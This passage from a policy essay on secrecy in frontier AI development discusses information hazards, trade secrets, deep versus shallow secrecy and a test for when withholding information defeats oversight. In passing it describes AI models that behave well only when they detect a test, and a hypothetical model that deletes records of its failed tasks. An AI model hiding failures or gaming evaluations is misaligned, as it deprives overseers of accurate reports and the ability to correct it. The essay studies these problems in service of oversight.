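The same method suits a flaw in an AI service that the developer runs itself, such as a prompt that defeats its safeguards, because the developer can fix the service for everyone at once. It works badly for weights that people have already downloaded, since the developer cannot force them to install a fix. It may not work at all for a dangerous biological finding with no remedy. A fixed publication date would make little sense for such a finding, but a developer could still set a date on which someone must review whether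 the reason for secrecy still holds.

### When the protective label covers too much

Governments were keeping secrets to prevent harm long before AI companies were, and they have often kept more than that purpose justified. In 2009 Steven Aftergood, who directed a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, distinguished three kinds of secrecy. Genuine national security secrecy protects information whose disclosure would threaten the country. Bureaucratic secrecy occurs because organisations tend to hold on to information, often out of caution or convenience. Political secrecy uses classification for political advantage, for example to avoid embarrassment, and documents classified for this reason can carry the same marking as those of the other two kinds.

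There is some evidence that officials use that stamp too broadly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reducing Government Secrecy* (2009), an appeals panel that the US government created in 1995 overturned the classification of information in most of the documents it reviewed. Most secrets may still be justified, because people presumably appeal the decisions that look weakest. But the agencies had defended the decisions that the panel overturned, so reversing them took someone outside the agencies.

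Aftergood's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses a more famous case. A US Army project called VENONA decrypted Soviet messages that contained strong evidence of spying, including evidence against Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States later executed. The secret may have been genuine at first, but the Soviets had learned of the project by the late 1940s, so secrecy no longer protected it from them. American officials still withheld the evidence for decades, while the public argued over whether Rosenberg and Alger Hiss, a State Department official, had been spies.

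The Intercept (2015) describes officials who use secrecy for justified purposes but also to hide mistakes, incompetence, failed policies and corruption. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, warns that restrictions on information "have often served special interests".

An AI company could have the same mixture of motives. Suppose it marks a 50-page report on biological risk as confidential. Five pages might help an attacker. Another 44 might be harmless, but nobody has separated them from the rest. The last page might show that managers released the model before the testers had finished. An outsider who knows only that the report is confidential cannot tell how many pages belong in each group.

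### Secrets that overseers keep

Overseers need to keep some secrets. Bostrom's examples of useful ignorance include medical trials in which patients do not know whether they are taking a placebo. For AI, the most common example is a held-out test, a set of questions that an evaluator keeps from the developer. If a model was trained on the questions and answers, a high score may reflect only memorization.

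Sometimes the evaluator must also hide that a test is taking place. To test whether a model misbehaves when it appears to be unobserved, the evaluator sets up a scenario that looks like ordinary work. A model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. The evaluator therefore has to keep the scenarios, and detailed descriptions of them, out of future training data. Some evaluators put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove them, but this works only if developers cooperate. Running a test can also expose it, because the developer usually operates the model and may be able to record the questions.

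A dispute over FrontierMath showed how an evaluator's secrets can cause problems. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. But OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, which it owned, and had access to many of the questions and solutions. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%, compared with below 2% for earlier models.

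Epoch disclosed OpenAI's involvement only around the time of that announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that its contract required OpenAI's permission for the disclosure, although Epoch was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Until the disclosure, the arrangement was a deep secret for most outsiders, who had no reason to ask whether an AI company had the answers.

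OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged Epoch to get the agreement in writing. Even a written promise would have left a gap. A comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a developer could use the problems to check whether a training tool works, then use the tool to improve its model, without training on the problems. This gives a reason to doubt the safeguard but doesn't show that OpenAI did it. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, but the version, the computing budget and the set of problems may all have contributed to the difference from the score OpenAI had reported.

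Epoch responded by preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information. For Tier 4, a later and harder set, it withheld both the questions and the solutions of 20 problems from OpenAI.

Withholding some problems from OpenAI made it possible to check whether access to the others gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of 48 problems over two runs, and that five of the eight were held out. The model therefore solved 25% of the 20 problems OpenAI could not see and 11% of the 28 it could. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in difficulty, but there is no sign that access raised the score.

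Keeping the problems private also meant that few people could check them for mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. Problems this hard would probably have contained errors anyway, but more people could have looked for them if the problems had been public. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

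Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a newer benchmark that avoids this trade-off. It consists of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, so there is no answer key to leak, and a computer can check any proof that a model writes in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Tests of dangerous behaviour rarely have this advantage, though cryptographic methods may let an evaluator prove some facts about a secret test without revealing it.

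### What the argument permits

Preventing harm can justify withholding particular content from particular people, for a reason the holder can state. A developer can keep a dangerous model's weights from almost everyone for as long as they remain dangerous. It can keep the details of a software flaw from everyone except those who can fix it, but usually only for weeks. Transcripts of biological-risk tests may be unsafe to publish, but the secrecy is meant to stop attackers, not government biosecurity experts. An evaluator has to hide its test questions from the developer but can let another evaluator check them.

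In *Secrecy in U.S. National Security*, Aftergood similarly doubts that one policy should cover all government secrets. A diplomatic message, the design of a submarine's navigation system and the plan for a hostage rescue differ in how much damage disclosure could do, how long they stay sensitive and how much the public needs to know.

A developer rarely gives away a secret by explaining why it is keeping it. It can say that it has withheld five pages of a test report because they show which tasks an attacker should give the model, and an overseer with access can check whether all five do. An idea hazard is harder, because describing what is missing may reveal that something dangerous is possible. Even then, the developer can explain its reasons confidentially to an official who has the authority to disagree. If the developer says only that the information is sensitive, nobody can check what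 harm it has in mind, who might cause it, or whether withholding the information would stop them.

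## Secrecy that protects independent thinking and planning

Most of what people inside an AI company keep to themselves would be useless to an attacker. It includes half-finished research plans, arguments about whether a test result is real, and abandoned proposals. The usual defence of keeping this material private is that people think and plan badly when others are watching, especially others who have power over them.

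### Bok's argument

The philosopher Sissela Bok gave the best-known version of this defence in *Secrets* (1982). She argued that some control over secrecy and openness protects four elements of human autonomy: identity, plans, action and property. Without such control, she wrote, people "could not remain either sane or free" (quoted in Lee's *Bok: Control Over Secrecy*).

Someone who knows a plan in advance has a chance to block it. An employee who is looking for another job would rather her manager didn't know until she has found one, because he could sack her first. *secrecy and personal control* (forthright.space, 2022) cites Bok's own examples, including a chess game, which would be pointless if the players knew each other's plans, and a peace initiative that fails because it became public too soon. Secrecy matters most to the weaker party, since the manager would have little to fear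 if the employee learned that he planned to change jobs.

Bok presumed that individuals should have partial control over what others know about their personal matters. She did not think they should have full control, because that would ignore anyone a secret might injure or betray. She also presumed that any control legitimate for some people should be legitimate for everyone, unless there is a special reason.

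Bok held that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does. Mahon argues in *Secrets vs. Lies* that keeping a secret may also need one, though a weaker one. If Bok is right, an overseer who wants a company's information must first explain why, whereas if Mahon is right, the company must first give a reason for refusing, though a slight one may be enough. Mahon defines keeping a secret as withholding information without deceiving anyone, so a company that publishes a misleading safety summary cannot defend the summary as mere secrecy.

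### From people to companies

According to Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, one of Bok's reasons for respecting confidences is the value of the relationships in which people share them. A couple, a research team or a trade union could hardly function if its members had to tell outsiders everything they told each other. The same argument can be made for a company, which is also a group of people who work together. Its secrecy would then be presumed legitimate unless someone gave a reason to end it.

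The argument that secrecy protects independent thinking is weaker when it is extended from groups to companies. A union's secrets usually protect its members, but a company's secrets can restrict its employees. For example, OpenAI once asked departing employees to sign an agreement that increased the company's control over information by reducing theirs.

Caulfield (2021), in *None of Your Business Ethics*, gives the example of a friend who wants to keep the colour of her winter coat secret. Her wish is odd, but it is enough reason not to look in her closet. Much of what a company knows, however, isn't about any person, and Caulfield doubts that an employee can make such information private merely by wishing to. For instance, a model's score on a hacking test doesn't identify the engineer who ran it.

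American law makes a similar distinction. Relyea (1986), in *Secrecy and National Commercial Information Policy*, explains that US courts have treated corporations as persons since the nineteenth century without giving them the privacy rights of individuals. When the law protects business information, it generally does so for economic reasons. Relyea also cites the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who thought that exposing certain core secrets could threaten an organisation's independence much as it threatens a person's. This is plausible for a newspaper that a government would like to close, though even that claim is instrumental, because independent newspapers matter for what they do for people. A company that justifies its secrecy by the benefits loses its claim when the secrecy does more harm than good, unlike a person, who can keep a diary private however bad it is.

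Some critics argue that companies must be transparent because they have no privacy to lose. Caulfield attributes this view to the legal scholar Russell Stevenson and thinks it overlooks the difference between a right to secrecy and a privilege. A right would oblige other people to respect the secret, while a privilege only means that the holder does nothing wrong by keeping it. Caulfield thinks companies often have the privilege without the right. He compares providing information to giving aid, which morality sometimes requires but not by default.

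A privilege of secrecy is enough to defend a developer that doesn't volunteer its test results to a curious stranger. It is a poor defence against a legislature that requires those results, because a privilege does not oblige anyone else to leave the secret alone. Caulfield reaches his permissive conclusion by considering what particular people owe each other in business. He says demanding duties of disclosure would have to come from a political view of what companies owe society, and he thinks the main theories of that kind face serious criticism. But most calls to oversee frontier AI are political in this sense, so his defence does little to rebut them.

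### Power over other people

Bok was much warier of secrecy practiced by people with power over others. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1982), she wrote, "Secret practices protect the liberty of some while impairing that of others." The reviewer noted that she tended to mistrust secrecy in the public sphere.

A frontier developer has some of that power. Five founders with an unfinished chatbot can change their plans without much effect on anyone else, but a company's decision about whether to run a model that can break into other people's networks could affect millions of people who had no part in it. The founders resemble the employee looking for another job, while the company is closer to the manager, so the presumption in favour of its secrecy should be weaker.

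Those outsiders also have plans to make. A student deciding whether to train as a programmer might choose differently if she knew how much programming a company's unreleased model could already do. A voter needs some idea of the risks to judge a candidate's policy on them. If Bok's presumption of equality applies, their ability to plan counts as much as the developer's, and secrecy that helps the developer's staff plan may leave many more people without information they need for their own plans.

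### What still counts in a company's favour

Companies need some internal privacy so that they can consider bad ideas and drop them. Suppose a team drafts a proposal to let a model change its own training code without human review, and the company rejects it. If the company had to publish every proposal, outsiders would react to a plan it had rejected, and the next team might not write its proposal down. An overseer loses little by not reading rejected proposals, as long as it can find out what the company did.

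Secrecy also protects a developer's independence from rivals, who could copy a research plan or hire the people working on it if they learned of it. Independence from government may matter more, because a government can have more power over a company than the company has over most other people. An official who reads a developer's plans in the name of safety could use them to press the developer to build surveillance tools first, or to drop a product that embarrasses a minister. This is close to Bok's original worry. It is a good reason to limit what officials may do with the information and to keep safety regulators apart from officials who buy or promote AI, but a weaker reason to hide the same information from a court or an independent evaluator.

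Secrecy can also encourage investment. Suppose a training method costs $60 million to develop and saves $40 million a year. If rivals can copy it at once, the developer will have to pass most of the savings on to customers to stay competitive, and may never recover its costs. If the method stays secret for two years, the developer saves $80 million, which is $20 million more than it spent.

An inventor who patents a method instead of keeping it secret must publish it, and in return gets an exclusive right to use it for a limited time. Relyea reports Stevenson's reasons why companies often prefer secrecy: patents cost more to obtain and defend, companies think secrecy protects better, rivals can read a published patent, and some innovations don't qualify for one. An AI developer with a patent would also have trouble finding out whether a rival was using its method inside a private data centre.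 Critics of trade secrecy object that society rewards inventors partly to spread their ideas, which secrecy prevents. Defenders answer that trade-secret law lets competitors discover an idea independently or work it out from a product, so few secrets last for ever.

The law also protects things like customer lists, which businesses would keep anyway, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. The other part of the case is moral, because stealing documents, bribing employees and breaking promises of confidence are wrong, and competitors who do these things benefit from work they didn't do. Employers who could not rely on confidentiality might hire only people they already trusted, such as friends and relatives, and might refuse to show their methods to an outside evaluator.

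Trade secrecy is defended as a way to reward invention and prevent theft. Both reasons support protecting a training method from a rival. They give much less support for hiding a failed safety test, because the failure isn't an invention that needs a reward, and a regulator who openly requests the result under a law isn't stealing it. Kapczynski's *The Public History of Trade Secrets* describes older US Supreme Court cases that rejected trade-secret claims when they conflicted with the public's right to know.

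### Whether exposure makes people less candid

The most common argument for private deliberation is that people who expect exposure will stop saying what they think, often called a chilling effect. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), but still ordered the president to hand over the Watergate tapes. *Opening Doors*, a paper on freedom-of-information laws, gives the example of Mitchell Sharp, a senior Canadian civil servant. He recalled that he left government in 1958 partly because the new prime minister had released a report Sharp had signed for the previous government.

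The legal scholars Eric Lane, Frederick Schwarz and Emily Berman argued in 2010 that the Court's view had little empirical basis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, secrecy can discourage candour, because dissenters may be more reluctant to speak if nobody outside will ever learn that they were right, and leaders can silence them more easily. Candour is also not always worth protecting, as when Nixon felt free to discuss using the CIA to obstruct an FBI investigation.

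European University Viadrina's *The New Yorker reviews Prof. Dr. Jana Costas' book Secrecy at Work* (2024) outlines the work of organisational researchers Jana Costas and Christopher Grey. They accept that companies may need secrets but warn that the people who share them can form a tight group that hides even the secrets' existence. Staff outside the group then cannot object to the secrets because they don't know about them.

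Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Until 1993, most of its members did not know that the Federal Reserve was keeping transcripts of what they said. The Fed then began publishing the transcripts, each about five years after the meeting. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to compare the topics members discussed before and after the change. They expected newer members to react more strongly, because those members still had reputations to make.

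The researchers found that members prepared more thoroughly (discipline) but also became more inclined to go along with the group (conformity). A measure of how much members influenced each other's discussion suggested that the discipline effect was larger. Publication therefore seems to have made the meetings better informed, though with somewhat less disagreement.

Voting records offer weak evidence that publishing the transcripts may have made some members much less willing to dissent. The committee includes governors, who work at the Fed's headquarters, and presidents of its regional banks. According to the Cato Institute's *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four of them after 1993. Their rate fell from more than five a year to one every five years. The presidents' rate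 fell much less, from about 4.6 a year to 3.6. The transcripts covered both groups, so publication alone cannot explain the difference, and governors may simply have agreed with the chairman more often.

The Fed study examined central bankers rather than AI researchers, and anyone could eventually read the bankers' exact words. A safety team whose records go only to an evaluator is less exposed. The study is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing internal debates in full, but it is weak evidence about whether an overseer should see them.

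### How pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

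The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted crews to report such near misses. But it punishes pilots who break the rules, and it recognised that this "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program", as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in April 1976.

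Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, as proof that she sent the report. For reports that go into the database, analysts remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the originals.

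Reporters also get limited protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if all these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

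NASA releases a lot of what it learns. Anyone can search the database of anonymised reports, and a monthly newsletter reprints extracts. When a report describes a hazard, NASA cannot order repairs, but it alerts whoever can fix the problem. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. It received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually gets more than 10,000. The growth suggests that people trust the system, but more flights and an online form may also have contributed. Nobody can say how many reports the same people would have sent without the promises. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor guide to how often mistakes happen.

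The system protects people who report near misses, and it makes the lessons public. The airline whose crew first missed the mountain had instead kept the lesson inside the company. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for protecting the people who report, but not for letting an AI developer keep its near misses confidential. Pilots are willing to report even though government analysts read every report. They seem to need assurance that a report won't be used against them more than they need privacy from every outsider.

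A similar system for AI would have to work in a much smaller industry. An anonymous report about a runway could come from any of thousands of pilots, but a detailed report about an unreleased model might narrow the source to one company and perhaps ten people. The body collecting the reports might have to delay some details or combine several cases before publishing. People who file reports would also need protection from their employers, who could guess who they were.

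### Emails about whether a model is safe

Private emails are a harder case because they mix facts that an overseer needs with guesses that staff should be free to make. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday a tester emails four colleagues to say that in 6 of 200 runs the model deleted the record of a task it had failed, though she adds that it may be nothing. One colleague suspects a bug in the test software, and another jokes that she panics before every launch. On Wednesday she fixes the bug and repeats the test, and the model deletes the record in 5 of 200 runs. Her manager decides this is acceptable. She objects in writing, and the company releases the model on time.

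An overseer could fairly demand both test results, the underlying logs and an explanation of the bug. It could also ask who approved the release, what evidence that person had, whether any qualified employee objected and how the manager answered. The overseer may want to examine the question raised by the objection, but it doesn't usually need the tester's name. It can also require the company to preserve the emails.

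The rest of the conversation can stay private. The guess about the bug was reasonable but didn't explain the result, and the joke has no bearing on the model. If staff expected to see such remarks in a newspaper, they might talk by phone instead, leaving no record to inspect later.

Now suppose the company states in its public safety report that it found no sign in testing that the model hides its failures. The test results contradict that statement, and the emails may show whether managers knew it was false. An investigator should then be able to read the relevant messages, including the names. The FAA's promise to pilots has a similar limit, since it does not cover deliberate violations. A serious accident after release would also justify reading the messages. The investigator could still leave the joke out of the published findings.

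The weakness of this arrangement is that the company writes the record of its own decision, so a manager who wants to avoid trouble can leave the objection out or make it sound trivial. The tester should therefore be able to read the entry, correct it and send her own version to the overseer without her manager's permission.

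## When withholding information defeats oversight

An overseer can ask for a tester's results only if it knows that the company has a model to test, so it matters whether a secret is shallow (the overseer knows something is being withheld) or deep (it doesn't). Scholars first drew this distinction for disputes between private parties, so it suits companies.

### How deep a secret is

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in 1988. Pozen's *Deep Secrecy* (2010) gives the example of an employee whose boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance. If she knows about the meeting, what people said there is a shallow secret, and she can decide whether to ask about it. If she has no idea the meeting happened, it is a deep secret, and vigilance won't help her because she has no reason to start looking. Scheppele thought the law should presume that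 deep secrets are unjust, although Pozen notes that some are kindly meant, such as a surprise birthday party.

Pozen, a legal scholar, applies the idea to governments, where many people may each know a little about the same secret. He treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

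Pozen's main example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know of it, the plot is a very deep secret. Each extra intelligence officer who learns of it makes a leak slightly more likely. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers would make more difference, because their job is to enforce the law, which prohibits assassinating foreign leaders. If the president publicly threatened to remove the prime minister "by any means necessary", outsiders would know roughly what to look for. But if the public learned everything just after the killing, he would still call the plot a deep secret, because by then nobody could stop it.

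Suppose 400 people at an AI company know about an unreleased model. If they all own shares in the company and have signed the same confidentiality agreement, they resemble the intelligence officers. Telling two safety inspectors could do more for oversight than telling another 400 employees.

### Why deep secrets are worse

Outsiders who know that a secret exists can still press for answers and offer advice. Pozen argues that a deep secret, whose existence they don't suspect, entirely removes their ability to criticise and check a decision. Most legal tools for forcing disclosure work only when somebody asks. People making requests under the US Freedom of Information Act must describe the records they want, and plaintiffs must know enough to make a claim. Even a judge who is determined to open the files must wait for someone to bring a case. Pozen warns that these tools may push officials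 towards deeper secrecy, because people don't request records they don't suspect exist.

Deep secrecy can also hurt the people who practise it. Outsiders who could have spotted a mistake don't come forward, and a small group of like-minded colleagues may talk itself into a bad decision. A member who objects has few people to appeal to, so she may go to the press. Pozen thinks something like this happened when Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the New York Times about a secret surveillance programme.

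People may need privacy to think and plan, as Bok argued, but this does not justify hiding that they are making a decision. Everyone knows that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private, and this does not seem to harm their discussions. An AI company could similarly tell a regulator that its staff had met to decide whether a model was safe, without disclosing everything they said.

Pozen accepts that deep secrecy sometimes has advantages. In his example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discovers a new virus but does not yet know how dangerous it is. Even a vague announcement might cause a panic, so officials tell nobody, and if the virus proves harmless, their decision may look right. But the agency's expertise is in public health. It has no special expertise in weighing a possible panic against people's chance to take precautions, and it makes that choice alone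 by not telling the White House or Congress. Pozen objects less to this sort of secrecy in a crisis if officials have clear authority and a narrow aim, disclosure would be very harmful, and they admit what they did as soon as they can.

### Public rules for private facts

If some secrets are acceptable, someone has to decide which ones. Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, distinguishes a secret from the decision to keep it. A first-order secret is the information itself, such as the name of an undercover agent. Second-order publicity means that the rules for keeping secrets are public, so citizens can debate the rules and hold officials accountable for how they apply them. Pozen explains that Americans can read the executive order under which officials classify the agent's name, even though the name itself is secret.

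Officials cannot ask the public to approve a particular secret, because asking would reveal it. Thompson compares this problem to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Pozen answers that the public can approve a type of secret in advance and review examples later.

However, a public rule may be so broad that nobody foresees what officials will do under it. During the Second World War, Americans expected their government to keep military plans secret, but they had no reason to expect that it was running radiation experiments on people. Thompson also accepts that some policies would fail if even their general outline were public, although Pozen notes that Thompson gives no examples.

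For frontier AI, second-order publicity could mean that a legislature openly debates what developers may withhold, from whom and for how long. Pozen also describes how Swedish government departments list their documents in an official register, so outsiders know that a document exists even if officials refuse to release it. A register of AI models could likewise list each model without revealing how the developer built it.

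Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in 1795. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) translates it, actions that affect other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle behind an action, so police can pass the test without announcing the date of a raid. Surprise raids would still work if police openly said that they sometimes conduct them. A developer could likewise announce that it hides its training methods from rivals, but it could hardly announce that it hides failed safety tests until customers have signed a contract, because customers would insist on seeing the results first.

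Passing Kant's publicity test does little to show that a policy is just, because Kant meant the test only as a way to recognise injustice. A sufficiently powerful ruler can announce an unjust policy without fear that anyone will stop it. The result also depends on how broadly someone words the maxim, the principle being tested. A developer could announce that it withholds "commercially sensitive information", which sounds reasonable and would cover a failed safety test. Philosophers have not settled how general a maxim should be.

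Some governments refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that such a policy can pass Kant's test if the public can debate the grounds for refusal and there are procedural checks. But a policy that is defensible in general may still hide a secret prison. The Blog of the APA (2026) gives the example of Poland's government, which would neither confirm nor deny that the CIA had secret prisons on its territory. According to Pozen, the CIA had been running such prisons around the world for perhaps four years when the Washington Post disclosed them in 2005.

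### Whether anyone can trust the overseer

When officials cannot tell the public about a secret, Pozen wants them to tell another branch of government or, failing that, another agency. The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that this is enough. His *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* opens with a newspaper cartoon in which an official admits his office has botched a job and asks whether to stamp the file secret or top secret. A legislator who reads the file may catch him, but only if she is willing to challenge his claim that disclosure would be dangerous.

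In *Secrets and Leaks*, Sagar argues that legislators and judges often defer to claims that disclosure would cause harm, because they lack the relevant information and cannot determine how great the harm would be. According to a review in the New Statesman (2013), he also thinks special interests can easily capture legislators and judges. Reviewing a secret afterwards may not help either, because the people under review may still control the evidence, as Sagar (2009) points out in *Who Holds the Balance*. *Too Many Secrets*, an article on intelligence agencies, adds that politicians who learn the secrets are insulated from public scrutiny. An overseer who learns secrets in private must therefore be trustworthy, and the public has little means of checking whether they are.

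Sagar concludes that whistleblowing is the best check on the abuse of secrecy. But a whistleblower has to know the secret, recognise that something is wrong and be willing to risk her career, and no one can ensure that such a person will come forward when needed. It seems better to keep the private overseer and make as much as possible about it public, including who runs it, what it may demand and how often it disagrees with the companies it oversees. If a regulator has considered 200 requests for secrecy and granted all of them, people have some reason to suspect that it defers to the companies. If it has refused 30, they have a little more reason to trust it, though they can't conclude much from either number without knowing the details of the cases.

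### A working test

These arguments suggest a working test for secrecy in AI development. It combines ideas from Pozen, Thompson, Kant and Sagar, none of whom proposed it in this form. An overseer can do its job only if it can take five steps:

1. Know that something exists, such as a model, a test result or a decision.
2. Ask about it, with a right to an answer.
3. Verify the answer.
4. Judge what the answer means.
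5. Act in time to make a difference.

Withholding information defeats oversight when it prevents one of these steps and no independent body with the power to act can carry out that step instead. For example, the public cannot verify a test result that it cannot see, but oversight still works if a regulator can verify the result and respond to it.

A secret is necessary if its holder has stated a reason for it, it covers no more than that reason requires, an independent body with power to act can see it, and someone reviews it so that it can expire. Pozen's account of depth supplies most of these conditions, including the importance of timing. The requirement of a stated reason comes from Thompson and Kant. Sagar's objection explains why the body must be independent and able to act, since a body that reads the file and then defers adds very little.

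Some secrets are unnecessary but do not defeat oversight. A company that won't say what it pays its cleaners, and gives no reason, fails the four conditions, but a safety regulator does not need the figure.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a developer finds a way of ordering its training data that cuts the cost of a model by a third. It keeps the method secret, saying that rivals would otherwise copy it. A regulator knows that developers have such methods and can ask about this one. Evaluators can test the finished model, so the regulator can learn much of what it can do without those details. If they find a danger, the regulator can restrict the model without knowing how the developer ordered the data. The secret doesn't prevent any of the steps of oversight, and the developer will have no reason to keep it once rivals discover the method.

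But the stated reason does not justify withholding everything a developer might call its recipe. A regulator may need to know whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, and a rival would learn very little from a yes or no. The regulator may also need to know whether one stage of training rewarded the model for reasoning that merely looked harmless. An independent body should be able to inspect the recipe for such things, even if it never publishes what it reads.

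Suppose a developer finds that its model can help with 9 of 40 steps in making a pathogen. It publishes that total and its decision to add safeguards, but withholds the pages that describe the nine steps, because they would show an attacker how to use the model. A government biosecurity laboratory reads those pages, repeats some of the tests, and has the legal power to delay the model's release. It also reviews the pages every year to check whether they still need protection. This secret is necessary, and it doesn't defeat oversight, because the laboratory can verify the result and act on it even though the public can't. If the laboratory received only the developer's summary, the same secret would defeat oversight, because nobody outside the company could verify the result.

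Suppose a developer sells one model and uses a much stronger one to write most of the code for its next system. It has told nobody outside the company about the stronger model, because it fears that rivals would speed up. A regulator that doesn't know the stronger model exists can't even ask who checks the code it writes.

The developer might reply that everyone knows AI companies have unreleased models, so the secret is shallow. Pozen discusses a similar problem with the atomic bomb. Americans expected their government to develop new weapons during the Second World War, but he assumes that hardly anyone outside the field could have expected a nuclear one. The bomb was therefore a shallow secret if described as a new weapon, and a deep one if described as a nuclear weapon. A practical way to choose between descriptions is to ask which one would change what the overseer does. An inspector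 who knows only that companies have internal models has nothing to inspect until they learn about this particular model.

Fear of rivals may justify keeping the model secret from the public for a while, but not from a regulator that can keep the secret. Telling the regulator eight months later, when the model goes on sale, would be too late, because the model would already have written the code. Regulators face the same difficulty with real unreleased models.

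A developer can defeat oversight by withholding how far below a danger threshold a model scored. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a certain class of dangerous tasks. It tests a new model on a sample of 100 and announces that the model "stayed below the threshold", but won't say by how much. If the model completed 12 tasks, a standard 95% margin of error puts its true success rate between about 6% and 18%, well below the threshold. If it completed 48, the range is about 38% to 58%, so the model may already have crossed the threshold, and the next model probably would.

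The developer says that publishing the exact score would show rivals how far it has got and help attackers identify which model is nearly good enough. An outside evaluator has seen the score and agrees that it is below the threshold, but cannot order the developer to do anything. A regulator can give orders but has seen only the announcement.

The evaluator and the regulator can together complete the five steps if the evaluator may tell the regulator that the margin is thin, and the regulator can respond before the developer trains its next model. They cannot if the evaluator may say only that it agrees with the developer. If the evaluator may say publicly that it has reservations but may not give the score, the test gives no clear answer, because some regulators would demand the score and others would do nothing, and nobody can predict which will happen.

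The developer could make the case easier by publishing a rough range, such as 40 to 50 tasks, though that would still give rivals and attackers some information. Such cases are plausible, since METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether real models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

### When the developer does not know either

In each of these cases the developer has the information the overseer wants, but often the developer doesn't have it either. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that the opacity of large AI models is a lasting property of the technology and not only a result of secrecy. A person with full access to a model's weights may still be unable to work out why it produced a particular output. Some tools try to explain outputs afterwards, but different tools can give contradictory explanations of the same output.

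Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, goes further and suggests that the kind of opacity changes as AI systems outstrip the people who oversee them. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies this problem, compared six arrangements:

- the use of risk-assessment software in sentencing by US courts
- the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI
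- the European Union's AI Act
- the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often propose as a model for AI
- the UK's AI Security Institute
- the voluntary commitments of frontier developers

Rost asked the same six questions, drawn from political theory, about each arrangement. For example, he asked whether an outside body could correct or halt the system, and whether the people it affects could contest decisions. He rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing, which gave 36 ratings. He then ordered the arrangements by how far the AI's abilities exceed the overseer's, leaving out the nuclear inspections, which he treated as an analogy. Sentencing had three strained or failing ratings, medical devices had one, the AI Act three, the UK institute four and the voluntary commitments six.

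He also identified six kinds of opacity and judged whether disclosure would cure each one:

| Kind of opacity | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary: the owner hides something that others could understand | Sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity: there is too much for the regulator to review | More than 1,250 medical devices | Partly |
| Regulatory: technical bodies turn broad legal principles into detailed standards | The EU AI Act | Partly |
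| Epistemic: inspectors have no reliable way to measure what matters | Nuclear-style inspection applied to AI | No |
| Adversarial: the AI system detects a test and changes its behaviour | Tests by the UK institute | No |
| Self-referential: the developer designs, runs and interprets its own checks | Voluntary commitments | No |

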